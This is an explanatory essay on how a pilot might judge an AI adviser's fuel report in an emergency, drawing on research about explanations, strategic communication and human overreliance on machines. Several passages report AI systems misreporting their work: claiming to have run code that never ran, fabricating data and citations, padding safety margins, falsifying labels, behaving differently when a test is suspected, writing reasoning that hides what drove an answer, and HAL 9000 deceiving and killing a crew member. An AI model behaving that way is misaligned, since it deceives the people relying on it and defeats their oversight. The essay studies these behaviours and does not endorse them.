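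Both methods depend on assumptions about the judge that may not hold aboard the ship. Researchers trained the verifier on problems whose answers they already had, and the people checking the solutions could do school mathematics. A debate also takes time to read, and a pilot with four minutes may have time for one objection and no reply. However, while the judges in the experiments often knew less than the debaters about the disputed facts, she can open a locker or read a dial that neither AI can see. A short debate is therefore most useful to her if it ends by identifying something she can look at.

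### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The pilot's easiest option is to ask the AI to explain its answer, but she has reason to be careful with the explanation. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, an explanation that made the AI's proposed path easy to trace reduced overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. In easy mazes it made little difference, since people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the answer. Overreliance also depended on how much effort the explanation took to follow and how much money was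 at stake. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain from it.

In the 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld drew on earlier research to argue more broadly that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. For instance, a list of the factors that influenced a prediction may be accurate without giving the user any way to tell whether the prediction is right.

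Later work with language models fits this account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they can spot an inconsistency without knowing the subject.

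Many current models also display a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before the final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display invites people to defer to the model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look like someone thinking. If users also believe it is cleverer than they are, they seem to have a good reason to let it decide. But the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and many users see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

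Their paper is a conceptual argument, and they say explicitly that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They still recommend that developers discourage people from asking a model for reasons, but discouraging the pilot from asking would be a mistake. An answer like "Orbital mechanics does not permit a return with this load" sounds authoritative but gives her nothing to check, so she would be better off without it. "I counted two tanks and assumed that the pod's shell stays attached" may or may not describe how the AI reached its answer, but she can compare both statements with the ship in less than a minute. If she finds a third tank, she has learned something important, even if the AI invented the rest of the explanation.

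## Error and deception in what an AI reports

An AI that can invent an explanation can also invent the figure it is explaining. But a false fuel figure may just as well come from a broken gauge, and a true figure can still mislead. The cause matters because the pilot can learn a lot by questioning the AI if a gauge is at fault, but an AI that is trying to make her leave the pod may choose every answer for that purpose.

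### Five ways a report can mislead

| What went wrong | In the pod example | What the pilot would see | Does a good test record protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The tanks hold 4,160 kg but the gauge reads 4,000 | Consistent figures and correct arithmetic, though a second gauge may disagree | Yes, if the tests included faults like this one |
| Invented calculation | No program worked out the 968 m/s | A precise figure with no log behind it, which may change if she asks again | Only if the testers checked that a calculation took place |
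| Omitted alternative | "The ship cannot return with the pod" is true, but the AI doesn't mention casting off the shell | Nothing wrong, because everything the AI told her is true | Only if the testers marked what the AI left out |
| Padded margin | The return needs 1,000 m/s and the AI reports 1,005, to keep the crew safe | A figure slightly worse than the truth | No, because padding helps ships arrive and so improves the record |
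| Lie for another goal | The AI reports that the reserve tank is empty, to save the company's fuel | Whatever figures support the lie | Very little, if the goal never conflicted with the truth in the tests |

An AI's track record protects best against honest error, because testers can break a gauge on purpose and see how the AI responds. Results alone are much less likely to reveal that the AI invented a calculation. For example, an AI with 300 safe arrivals on well-fuelled trips could have answered "the ship will get home" every time without calculating anything.

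Padding is the easiest of the five to sympathize with, but it could still kill the colleague. Like the 5 m/s reserve, it rules out bringing the colleague home without the pod's shell, and the pilot can't give up a reserve that is hidden inside another figure. She may be able to detect padding from records of past trips. If the AI's forecasts were unbiased, the ship should have arrived with more propellant than forecast about half the time, and the chance of it doing so on all of the last 12 trips would be 1 in 4,096. But a gauge that always reads low would produce the same pattern.

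Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can lie, since lying normally means asserting something one believes to be false. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs and counts it as lying if it contradicts them under pressure. This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had confused. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and the leading models of the time showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. So even if the AI had a long record of correct answers, the pilot would have little evidence about whether it would lie to her if it had a reason to.

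The benchmark measures how models respond to pressure that its designers wrote into the prompts, and nobody knows whether a fuel emergency would have a similar effect. The pilot can still borrow the method by asking, before she mentions the pod, what delta-v a 10,500 kg ship gets from 4,000 kg of propellant, and comparing the answer with what the AI tells her later.

### Why an adviser's aims affect what it can tell you

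An AI that pads its margins shares the pilot's goal of getting the crew home and disagrees only about how much safety is worth. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that even a mild disagreement like this limits how much an adviser can credibly say. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

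Let the shortfall be the mass that the pilot has to throw out, in tonnes. The AI knows the shortfall. She knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She wants to throw out exactly what she must, since too little leaves the ship short and too much wastes food and equipment. The AI would like her to throw out 0.1 tonnes more than that. Both have quadratic losses, so an error twice as large is four times as bad:

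Pilot's loss = (mass thrown out − shortfall)²

AI's loss = (mass thrown out − shortfall − 0.1)²

If she believed whatever figure the AI gave, it would report 0.1 more than the truth. Since she knows this, she would subtract 0.1, so the AI would have to add 0.2, and so on without end, which means she can't rely on any exact figure it reports.

A vague message can. Let the AI say only "low" or "high", with the border between them at c. When she hears "low", she throws out the average of the low range, c/2. When she hears "high", she throws out (1 + c)/2. The AI will use the words honestly only if, exactly at the border, it likes both actions equally. Its favourite action there is c + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

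c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

c = 0.3

The AI can credibly tell her only whether the shortfall is below or above 0.3 tonnes. It can't credibly report three ranges, because the same condition at each border makes every range 0.4 tonnes wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest had almost no width, the three would span 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 tonnes, and the full range is only 1 tonne.

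In the pod example, the shortfall is about 389 kg. The AI says "high", and she throws out 650 kg, 261 kg more than necessary. This ignores the time it takes to unbolt things. Over all possible shortfalls, her typical error (root mean square) is about 176 kg, compared with 289 kg without any message. The AI's message therefore helps, but much less than the exact figure it has would.

The larger the disagreement, the less the AI can credibly tell her. If the AI's preferred amount were only 10 kg above hers, its reports could credibly distinguish seven ranges. With a gap of 250 kg or more, they would carry no information.

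Vague messages also leave the AI worse off. With them, the amount she throws out typically differs from the AI's preferred amount by about 202 kg. If the AI could bind itself to tell the truth, she would always throw out 100 kg less than its preferred amount. In this model, she would also do better to let the AI decide, because it would throw out 100 kg too much every time, which is less than her typical error of 176 kg with vague messages. This is no longer true if the AI's aims are much further from hers.

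These results assume that the AI knows the exact shortfall and that the pilot knows how far, and in which direction, its goal differs from hers. They also assume that both reason perfectly about each other, that the AI can send any message without penalty, that she can't check what it reports, and that the two will never deal with each other again. The assumption about reasoning may well fail for a language model. If an AI always adds 100 kg because of a line in its instructions, and doesn't change that amount to offset her correction, she can subtract 100 kg and recover the exact figure.

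Checkable evidence changes the result even if the AI adapts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an earlier one, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the AI can open the raw sensor log to prove the shortfall, and the pilot knows it can. When the shortfall is large, the AI will show her the log to get her to throw out a lot. If it stays silent, she can infer that the shortfall isn't one of the largest, so the AI has a reason to show her the log for the next largest too. The same reasoning applies to each smaller shortfall in turn, until silence means there is none. She should therefore ask for the log and be suspicious if the AI has it but won't show it. The argument fails if the log might be missing for an innocent reason, such as a fire in the sensor bay.

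Repeated dealings also help discourage exaggeration. If the AI will advise the same crew for years, and they can compare its forecasts with what happened, an exaggeration today can lead them to distrust it later. This works poorly in an emergency, because the crew may never deal with the AI again and may never discover that a figure was false.

### Reports of work that never happened

Cases of AI models inventing calculations are well documented. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. When asked for a large random prime number, it gave a number and said it had generated and tested it with a program. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a slip in copying the result. In other conversations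 it claimed to have done the work on its own laptop.

Transluce found these cases through conversations that people and automated agents wrote to draw them out, so the study doesn't show how often o3 did this in ordinary use. Later models have since replaced o3, but one explanation that Transluce suggested is still useful. The model could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record of this and may have made up a plausible story. The pilot should therefore ask the AI to show its inputs along with the verdict, rather than ask afterwards how it reached the verdict.

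OpenAI now tests for something similar by giving a model a task that would normally need a web search, disabling the search tool, and counting how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8 percent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6 percent. When OpenAI gave Astra a simulated time limit of four minutes, its rate was 3 percent. That is still low, but a simulated time limit is very different from an emergency, and admitting that a search tool is unavailable is easier than noticing that a fuel sensor has failed.

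*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, describes six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In one case, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county couldn't find the figures, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. An unreleased agent found the correct names of some large lakes but couldn't supply the required citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote notes to itself about hiding errors from its user.

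The county figures are close to the pilot's case, because a failed sensor also leaves a number missing. The lakes example is a warning that a true answer can come with worthless evidence. But OpenAI chose these six cases because they were concerning, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the total number of cases.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

The pilot might hope to catch an invented figure by reading the AI's written reasoning. Researchers call that reasoning faithful if it reflects how the AI reached the answer.

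In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions, and explanations that left it out tended to be longer than those that included it.

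*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was wrong even though the sum was right, which suggests that an unfaithful account need not be a lie, since the model may have no access to its own workings.

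Newer models can do more without writing anything down. According to the publication Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes while reasoning. In one test from the system card, OpenAI asked models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else while working on it. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

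Written reasoning can still be useful. Astra did these things because OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide a long and complicated chain of reasoning inside unrelated text. None of these experiments tested a model that passes a problem to a separate program, as the ship's AI would do with the search for a route. In that case, the pilot can read the program's own log of its inputs and outputs, which is better evidence than the AI's reasoning. A missing log would be a reason to suspect that the AI never ran the search.

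### Deceptive reports by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also measured how often its models misreport their own work, for example by claiming to have finished or checked something when they hadn't. On coding tasks chosen because they tended to provoke this, GPT-5.6 Sol did it four times as often as Astra. Because the tasks were chosen this way, the comparison between the models is more informative than either model's rate.

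Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for strategic deception. One simulated task involved labelling data for research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction, so a pilot may not be able to test an AI's honesty by asking it again.

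Apollo put little weight on the low rate. It had only three days for testing, and in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently on a real ship. It might also treat a real emergency as a test, because such emergencies are much more common in tests than in life.

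To estimate rates in more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 percent) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135 percent). It flagged milder misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or success, in 13.62 percent of Astra's runs. A pilot is therefore far more likely to encounter an AI that overstates its confidence than one that deliberately works against her. However, these were software tasks, and no lives depended on the reports.

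Honesty has not improved steadily from one model to the next. In late September OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also says it was dishonest with testers about which actions it had taken. Neither account gives a rate or describes the tests, so we can't tell how much worse the model was. But a crew shouldn't assume that an upgraded AI is as honest as the version they tested.

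### Training for honest reports

Developers can train models against deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model to consult written principles, including one against deception, before it acts. In controlled tests, this training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

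Another method is to reward a model's honesty separately from its work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model answer a request and then write a confession saying whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so admitting to cheating on the main task did not reduce the model's reward. On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time.

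In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the method is meant to remove the difference in aims, at least for the confession. It can't give the model information it lacks, and many of the failures to confess seem to have occurred because the model hadn't detected its mistake.

Researchers at Anthropic studied models that make statements they believe to be false. The techniques that worked best were training on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. A pilot can't retrain her AI during an emergency, but she can easily tell it that she wants the truth, including anything it is unsure about.

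Even if honesty training worked perfectly, the AI would still pass a wrong gauge reading on to the pilot.

### Why a false fuel figure is more likely to be an error

The main argument against worrying too much about deception is that honest mistakes can endanger a flight on their own. Gauges drift, people accidentally leave tanks off lists, and the pilot's margins are so thin that a small error is enough. Air Canada 143 ran out of fuel because several honest people used the wrong conversion factor.

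The argument depends on how the two rates compare. Suppose that honest errors reverse the verdict in 2 percent of close cases like hers. That figure is invented, but published rates can stand in for deception, if every flagged action is treated as a false report that reverses the verdict:

| Assumed rate of deception | Where the rate comes from | Share of false verdicts due to honest error |
|---|---|---|
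| 0.063% | Serious flags for GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks | 97% |
| 0.135% | The same for GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% |
| 0.4% | Covert actions by o3 after training | 83% |
| 13% | Covert actions by o3 before training | 13% |

In the first three rows, honest error is a much more likely cause than deception. In the last row, deception is more likely, but that result comes from an older model without the training, in situations that researchers designed to elicit deception.

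Someone who fears deception can reply that the pilot's situation might also give the AI a motive to deceive. On a routine trip, the AI has no reason to misreport the fuel. The conflict arises only when a human wants to take a risk that the AI's instructions tell it to prevent, as the pilot does. A deception rate averaged over thousands of ordinary tasks would hide this. This is a good reason not to rely on the top rows alone, but it gives more reason to expect padding and omission than outright lies, because an AI built to protect the crew can usually prevent the risk by being cautious.

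On present evidence, the pilot should look first for a bad reading or a tank left out of the calculation. Inspecting the reserve tank herself would expose either a mistake or a lie about its contents. She needs to consider deception separately only when her next check relies on what the AI tells her.

### HAL 9000 and the antenna unit

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a crew has to make this judgment. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, reports that a unit in the antenna that links the ship to Earth will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole bring the unit inside, test it and find nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission control reports that a twin computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. HAL blames human error and points to the perfect record of the 9000 series.

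The crew tested the unit and found no fault, which is evidence that HAL's report was false. The result gives almost no indication of whether HAL was mistaken or lying, since a sound unit would pass the test in either case. HAL suggested reinstalling the unit and letting it fail. If it had still been working after 72 hours, the crew would have been more confident that HAL was wrong but still wouldn't have known why.

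If bad data from the antenna had misled HAL, a twin with the same data should have made the same mistake, so their disagreement suggests that the trouble was in HAL. It could still have been either a fault or a motive. In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel *2010*, the cause is a mixture of both. HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, and these conflicted with its basic task of reporting accurately.

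Bowman and Poole could stop trusting HAL's forecasts without knowing whether HAL was mistaken or lying, and they agreed to disconnect it if it proved to be wrong. But they planned as though HAL were merely broken. Poole took a small craft outside to put the unit back, and HAL, which could control the craft, used it to kill him. If the crew had thought there was even a small chance that HAL was lying, they would have had reason to keep Poole inside until they had disconnected it.

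## How people rely on machines in emergencies

By the time Poole went outside, he and Bowman no longer trusted HAL's forecasts, but they still relied on HAL because it could control the craft Poole was in. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards a machine that they often measure with a questionnaire, from reliance, which is what a person does with the machine's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The pilot is in that position if the engine must fire before she can check the AI's figure.

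### Two kinds of mistake

Overreliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. In the pod example, the AI advises the pilot to leave the pod behind:

| | The ship really can't return with the pod | The ship could have returned with the pod |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the advice | Correct reliance: she gets home | Overreliance: she abandons her colleague for nothing |
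| She rejects the advice | Underreliance: the ship runs out of propellant with both aboard | Correct rejection: both get home |

A person can make either mistake while reasoning well. In the earlier calculation, the AI told 143 pilots "impossible" and was wrong in 45 of those cases. If all 143 leave their pods, 45 have overrelied, though they had the same reasons to leave as the other 98.

The rate of overreliance also depends on whether it is calculated over all decisions or only those where the AI is wrong. A pilot who always follows an AI that is right 95 percent of the time overrelies in 5 percent of all her decisions, but in 100 percent of those where the AI is wrong. The 5 percent mostly reflects how often the AI errs, while the 100 percent measures how she responds to its errors. Published studies use both rates, so their percentages can be hard to compare.

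Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation, can lead to two kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If a tank were leaking and the AI gave no warning, a pilot who never looked at the gauge would be making an error of omission. The paper also cites a review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An AI with 300 safe arrivals may therefore be the hardest kind for a crew to doubt when it is wrong.

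### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues describe a well-known experiment on overreliance in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They didn't know the study was about emergencies. The robot guided half of them well. With the others, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the conference room, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

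While the volunteers were behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs, but all 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

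The researchers then tried worse robots on smaller groups. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, gives the size of two of them. Five people met a robot that had stopped moving, and six met one that gave plainly wrong directions, towards a dark room with no visible way out. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers in all the groups followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. (Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that all the volunteers followed it, which fits only the first 26.)

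The result is striking, but the groups were small. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all the people in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18.

The first 26 may also not have made a mistake. There was an exit at the back, and the hallway they had used was full of smoke. Their behaviour shows that they ignored the robot's record, but even someone who didn't trust the robot could defend the choice. The people who followed it towards the dark room are a clearer case of overreliance, but that group had only six people.

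The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure, whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Wagner gave a simpler explanation in his slides: few of the volunteers noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. These explanations call for different remedies. Telling people to be more sceptical might make them defer less to an authority, but it would not help someone who has never seen the other door. Similarly, the pilot could accept the AI's answer without trusting it much, if it keeps her attention on the pod and she never thinks of the shell.

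Earlier on-screen tests had led the team to expect the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. In simulations of this kind, most people stopped following a robot after one mistake. Wagner reports that an apology or a promise could persuade some of them to follow it again, depending on when the robot gave it. An apology or a promise is a poor reason to follow a robot again, because it doesn't repair the robot's navigation.

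People also followed a robot in a later staged evacuation, which suggests that the 2016 result was not a fluke of one small group. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning while their 112 subjects thought they were in a different experiment. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent followed it. This measures reliance rather than overreliance, since a distant exit can still be safe.

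### Random advice about whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants control a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

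The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The researchers also reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants did not find out during the task whether an answer was right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
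| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024) applies the often repeated figure of two thirds to the research as a whole, but the figure fits the second experiment better than the first.

Because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed with a participant was right only when the participant was wrong. In the first experiment that was about 28 percent of the time, so participants would have done best to ignore it. Instead, they reversed 58.3 percent of their answers, which lowered their accuracy. They were more likely to keep an answer that was right, so 53.8 percent of their final answers were correct, compared with about 46 percent if they had reversed the same share regardless of whether the answers were right. Those who kept their answers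 had also been more confident in them (66 on a scale of 100) than those who switched (49).

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9 percent of the time when a humanlike figure disagreed, and 65.1 percent of the time when a machine displayed its answer in a text box. An AI that shows a pilot its answer as plain text could have almost as much influence as one with a face and a voice.

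Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. They suggest that participants might have realised something was wrong because the robot disagreed with them half the time, but this would have been very hard to notice. A robot answering at random would agree with a participant in six of 12 trials on average. A robot that was right 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the participant's own, would agree with someone who was right 72 percent of the time in about 63 percent of trials, or between seven and eight of 12.

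Someone who believed the robot was right 80 percent of the time would also have had good reason to switch, because the robot would then have been right in about 61 percent of disagreements. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. They overrelied by the definition above, but their mistake was assuming the robot was competent. Given that assumption, it was sensible to change an uncertain answer. The pilot can avoid the same mistake by asking what evidence she has that the AI is good at this kind of question.

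### From a staged emergency to a real one

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and most participants probably knew it. Wagner reports that volunteers rated the smoke-filled building low for realism. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took their task seriously, but that it was not particularly stressful and did not resemble how the military identifies targets. They call for tests with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

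Real danger could either reduce or increase overreliance on a machine's advice. People may check the advice more carefully when a mistake would kill them, much as participants in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) overrelied less when more money was at stake. But fear could also make them less able to check it.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compares a physical robot-guided evacuation with a repeat of it in virtual reality. In both versions, people chose the same exits at similar rates, took about the same time to leave and reported similar trust in the robot. Virtual reality can therefore stand in for a staged alarm in a real building. Neither version involved a real fire, so their agreement does not establish that people behave the same way when a building is burning.

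There is also little evidence about experienced people. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. The robot and drone experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can follow bad advice even when they think lives are at stake, but they don't show how often a trained pilot would do so with her own life at risk.

### West Point cadets and the general public

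In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who had some of the relevant training. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong and was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken part in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

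In the easier rounds, where the picture always showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. If the AI was wrong in about half of those trials, cadets followed roughly 8 percent of the wrong advice they received and the public 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues get almost the same figures from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

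Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets volunteered, were better at identifying aircraft to begin with, and took the test three years later than the public, after a lot of news about AI.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures, which would make underreliance the bigger problem, are doubtful. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 trials, and the AI was probably right in about 258 of the 516. Cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds. At that rate, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 59 of the 258 trials, and they could have rejected correct advice only in those. Many of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably cases where a cadet already agreed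 with the AI and had nothing to change.

A different result is more useful to the pilot. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for the tested advisers and 4.6 percent for the others, while the public treated both alike. The descriptions did not predict whether the advice in the experiment was right, but outside it a record of testing is one of the better reasons a user can have to trust a machine, as discussed under computational reliabilism. At least some people seem to give weight to that record even with seconds to decide.

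### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, on a task in their own field. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with a working AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

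To measure how far advice moves someone's estimate, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the pilot first guesses that she must throw out 250 kg, the AI calculates 389 kg, and she settles on 320 kg. She has moved 70 kg of the 139 kg between her guess and the AI's figure, so the weight is 70/139, or about 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1.

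| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers that became wrong in line with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

In the last two rows, an estimate counts as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, because some genetic tests need a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong estimate. In 29 cases, the AI's correct figure replaced an expert's error.

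The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but when experts crossed the threshold to agree with it, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The pilot's decision also depends on which side of a threshold a number falls. Advice that improves her estimate of the ship's delta-v by 20 m/s on average could still move it to the wrong side of 1,000 m/s.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts who estimate the same image twice do not always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens. The larger errors under time pressure, 27.8 points compared with 19.4, could also easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

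### Whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance

The increase in weight from 0.48 to 0.54 is firmer evidence that experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to mental load, because someone with less capacity to work out an answer relies more on one that is already available. They also acknowledge that earlier findings conflict. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that time pressure increased dependence on automation, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on it less when time was critical. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on the task.

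Tasks might differ in their results because using the advice saves time in some and not in others. Judging the share of tumour cells by eye is slow and difficult, while the AI's number can be read at a glance. When people can do the task itself at a glance, reading a second opinion would take extra time, and a person in a hurry might skip it. These studies did not test that explanation, but it would account for results in both directions. If it is right, the pilot would be expected to rely on the AI, since "the pod must be left" takes a second to read and her own estimate takes minutes.

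It makes sense to rely more on a machine under pressure when the pressure worsens a person's judgment but not the machine's. Without the AI, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they had only ten seconds, while the time limit had no effect on the AI's accuracy. The pilot, however, also has to consider whether the emergency has made the AI worse. If a collision has damaged the propellant gauge, the AI may have become less reliable just when she most wants to depend on it.

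The experiment created time pressure only with a countdown on a screen, while Rosbach and colleagues note that in a hospital the pressure usually comes from the number of cases. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. That could protect a veteran pilot from overreliance, but her confidence would also make it easier to dismiss a correct warning.

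### Test pilots with an AI assistant

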